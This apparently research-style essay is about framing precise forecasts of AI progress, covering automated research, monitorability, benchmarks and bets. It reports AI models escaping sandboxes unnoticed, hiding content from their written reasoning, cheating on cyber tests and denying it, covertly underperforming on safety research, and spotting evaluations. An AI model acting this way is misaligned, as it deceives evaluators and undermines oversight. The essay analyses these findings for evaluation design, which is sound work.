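A company and outside reviewers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

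METR has measured the speed of progress as well as the share of work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

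Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and only 1.4 times with other companies' models included. A forecast that "the pace will reach 2.5 times" could therefore come true or fail just because the method changed.

A forecaster also can't convert the share of work into the speed-up, or the reverse. If AI took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and did it instantly, the work would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.8 times from AI alone. The difference may arise because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or because the two figures measure different things.

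A better question would use neither figure.

> There is a 30% probability that AI will carry out at least half of Anthropic's AI research in October 2027. An outside evaluator draws 100 of the research projects that finished that month, excluding the main training runs of new models. A project's chance of selection is proportional to the computing it used. A project counts as carried out by AI if people spent less than an hour on it in total, from choosing the question to checking the result. The evaluator publishes the count by 31 January 2028. If Anthropic does not admit an evaluator, the forecast is scored using the same audit at OpenAI, or failing that at Google DeepMind. If no audit takes place, the forecast is void.

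Choosing projects by computing power keeps many tiny experiments from deciding the result. A sample of 100 is large enough for a clear answer unless the true share is close to half. If the share were 60%, the evaluator would find fewer than 50 such projects only about 2% of the time.

Access is the main difficulty. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. It redacted much of METR's evidence but let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The forecaster should therefore get the company to agree beforehand that the evaluator may publish a single number, the count out of 100. A first audit now would also help, because nobody knows the current count, and without it the 30% is little more than a guess.

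### "Models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor"

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, AISI warned that oversight was likely to get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which presents AISI's December results, confirms the direction. According to its abstract, some properties are weakening faster than the team anticipated, but measuring how much faster would require a numerical forecast.

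The main figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier models | Recent models | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, in a strong competition student's time | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | The times are estimates of difficulty |
| Escapes from a simulated sandbox without an alarm | Under 15% of attempts | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (an unnamed developer's model) | Weakest sandbox; the monitor sees actions but not reasoning |
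| Leaving named content out of written reasoning | Less successful | More successful, but still hard over tens of thousands of words | Only when told to |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Anyone forecasting how often models will escape one has to specify whether the rate is a share of attempts or of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The published rate of 45% covers only the runs where it tried, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If a later model refused in 90% of runs and escaped unnoticed in 80% of its attempts, the published rate would rise from 45% to 80%, but the share of all runs would fall from 16% to 8%.

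The mathematics measure is simpler.

> There is a 75% probability that, by 31 December 2027, AISI will report a model that can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that take a strong competition student at least 80 minutes. AISI measures this as it did for its December 2026 report, on problems that were not in the model's training data. If AISI publishes no comparable figure, the forecast comes true if any later model scores higher than OpenAI's best model of November 2026 on OpenAI's measure of ability without written reasoning. An arbitrator chosen in advance settles disputes.

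Doubling the time is a modest threshold after a rise from six minutes to 40. With a much higher threshold, there would be too few suitable problems to test, since even the International Mathematical Olympiad allows an average of 90 minutes per problem.

The fallback comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It is easier to satisfy than the main condition, and OpenAI would be grading its own models, but using it is better than voiding the question. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent, which supports a high probability. A general slowdown in capabilities or a deliberate effort by developers to keep reasoning visible would lower that probability.

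OpenAI measures how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control their reasoning text, and it calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve hard problems without written reasoning might still write everything down, so the forecaster should ask a separate question about control. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that control was low across leading models. By December, AISI was finding that recent models had more control, so the March result was already a poor guide to them.

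### Trends, real work and exclusions

Before choosing a threshold, a forecaster should extend the existing trend to the deadline, which Barnett and Besiroglu did not do. It also helps to check the highest possible score. In the AI Digest survey, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven problems.

A benchmark forecast is more informative when the author pairs it with a measure of real work. The author could pair the stall question with a question about Epoch's tests on its own employees' tasks, such as whether any model will meet the staff standard on at least three of the 11 tasks by November 2027. If the index rises by 14 points and no model meets the staff standard on three tasks, AI will have improved much more at tests than at this kind of work.

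Forecasts can also use revenue, but the companies' combined revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to the time of writing. It also notes that Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. If OpenAI started at $10 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic started at $1 billion and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. Forecasting each company's revenue separately avoids this problem.

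The author should also write down what would not count. This matters most for tests of dangerous skills, because models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught cheating on cyber tasks by all five models it tested, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left behind has not shown that it can break into a computer. A question about hacking should exclude that run, even though a question about unwanted behaviour should include it.

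A forecaster who predicts a stall and doesn't intend to count gains from longer reasoning also has to state that exclusion in the question. Readers will then see that the forecast covers much less than its headline suggests.

### Deliberate slowdowns

A sceptic could win a bet on technical limits because governments or companies decided to slow AI down. One of the readers who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked for a clause to cover this case, and Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development.

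A loose clause would help whoever was losing, because companies delay models for many reasons. The two questions about the index and automated research could use this one:

> The forecast is void if, before the deadline, at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly confirm that they have held back the training or release of a more capable model for 90 days or more, under a law or a public agreement made for safety reasons.

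Voiding throws the forecast away just when it might be interesting, so the author can instead publish separate probabilities for each case. Suppose a slowdown has a 25% chance. A stall has a 60% chance if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of a stall is then

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 22.5%

which is more than twice the author's estimate for the technical question alone. A reader who saw only the 22.5% could easily mistake a view about politics for a view about scaling.

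### Paying first when one side expects a catastrophe

A person who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because they couldn't use the winnings if they were right. Bryan Caplan solved this problem in a 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction from AI, by paying him $100 upfront. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

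This works like a loan that the borrower doesn't expect to repay. If someone receives x now and owes y later only if the world survives, the break-even probability of catastrophe is

1 − x(1 + r)^n / y

where r is the yearly interest rate after inflation and n the number of years. Without interest, Caplan's bet breaks even at 50%. At 2% a year for 13 years, the $100 is worth about $129 by the deadline, and the break-even probability falls to about 35%. Interest matters in ordinary long bets too. A reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that someone who risked $1,500 to win $500 by 2030 could expect to do better in an index fund.

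The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay many years later, after the borrower has been publicly wrong. For most capability forecasts, a short deadline is simpler. AI could pass any of the three thresholds above while money still has value, so bets on them need no advance payment unless one side thinks disaster would follow almost immediately.

### Models that suspect a test

All these forecasts assume that a test shows what a model can do or how it behaves. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

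For forecasts about behaviour, this makes good results much less informative than bad ones. Suppose a tester runs a model 500 times and it never misbehaves, but in 96% of the runs it considers the possibility that it is being tested. It gave no sign of suspicion in only 20 runs. Twenty clean runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with the model misbehaving up to 14% of the time when it suspects nothing. If the model had misbehaved, its suspicion would do little to weaken the evidence against it.

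A model may do badly on a task because it can't do it or because it holds back. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a leading model held back on the kind of work that alignment researchers most want help with. A high score shows that a model has the ability, provided it didn't cheat, but a low score only sets a lower limit on what it can do. Questions of the form "a model will do X by this date" are therefore safer than questions of the form "no model will be able to do X".

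The 96% would be a poor target for a forecast. It counts only suspicion that the model wrote down, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. If the figure fell to 50% next year, models might have become less suspicious, or they might have stopped mentioning it. A forecaster could instead predict how much a model's behaviour will differ between tests and ordinary use, as measured by an outside evaluator from a developer's records. That would be harder to arrange, but a smaller difference would be an improvement.

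### What precise questions miss

Precise forecasts often don't measure what people are worried about. People who fear engineered epidemics, for example, don't care about a score on a virology test. Forecasters can narrow this gap by asking several questions about the same worry and explaining what each possible result would imply. Some of the gap will remain, but vague claims have the same gap, and it is harder to see in them.

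Measures also lose their value when developers aim at them. According to Epoch AI, some people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. Aiming at safety measures in this way could do harm. For example, a developer could train a model not to mention tests, which would lower the count of runs where it voices suspicion of being tested without making it any less suspicious. Evaluators can keep some tasks secret until the deadline, as one reader suggested for the bet on image prompts. They should also avoid defining safety publicly by a single number, because that gives every company a reason to prioritize improving that number.

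*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) raises another objection, arguing that people who predicted AI capabilities well did so largely by extending trend lines, and that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Forecasters can't use trend lines to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or how the public will respond to an accident.

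Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he co-authored *AI 2027*. He correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. He was wrong to expect that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would greatly increase propaganda. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake when it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, as they still compete.

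These cases all come from one forecaster and his colleagues, and the categories overlap. For example, Kokotajlo also overestimated how far AI would change people's political views, which is partly a question about what AI can do. But the AI Digest survey of 421 people found a similar pattern. Its median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. The result fell within 73% of participants' 80% intervals on that question and 58% on revenue, compared with an average of 81% on the benchmarks.

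A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting laws or elections, and the two kinds of forecast should have separate scores. They are hard to separate fully, because a forecast about AI in 2028 with no slowdown clause is partly a forecast of what governments will do.
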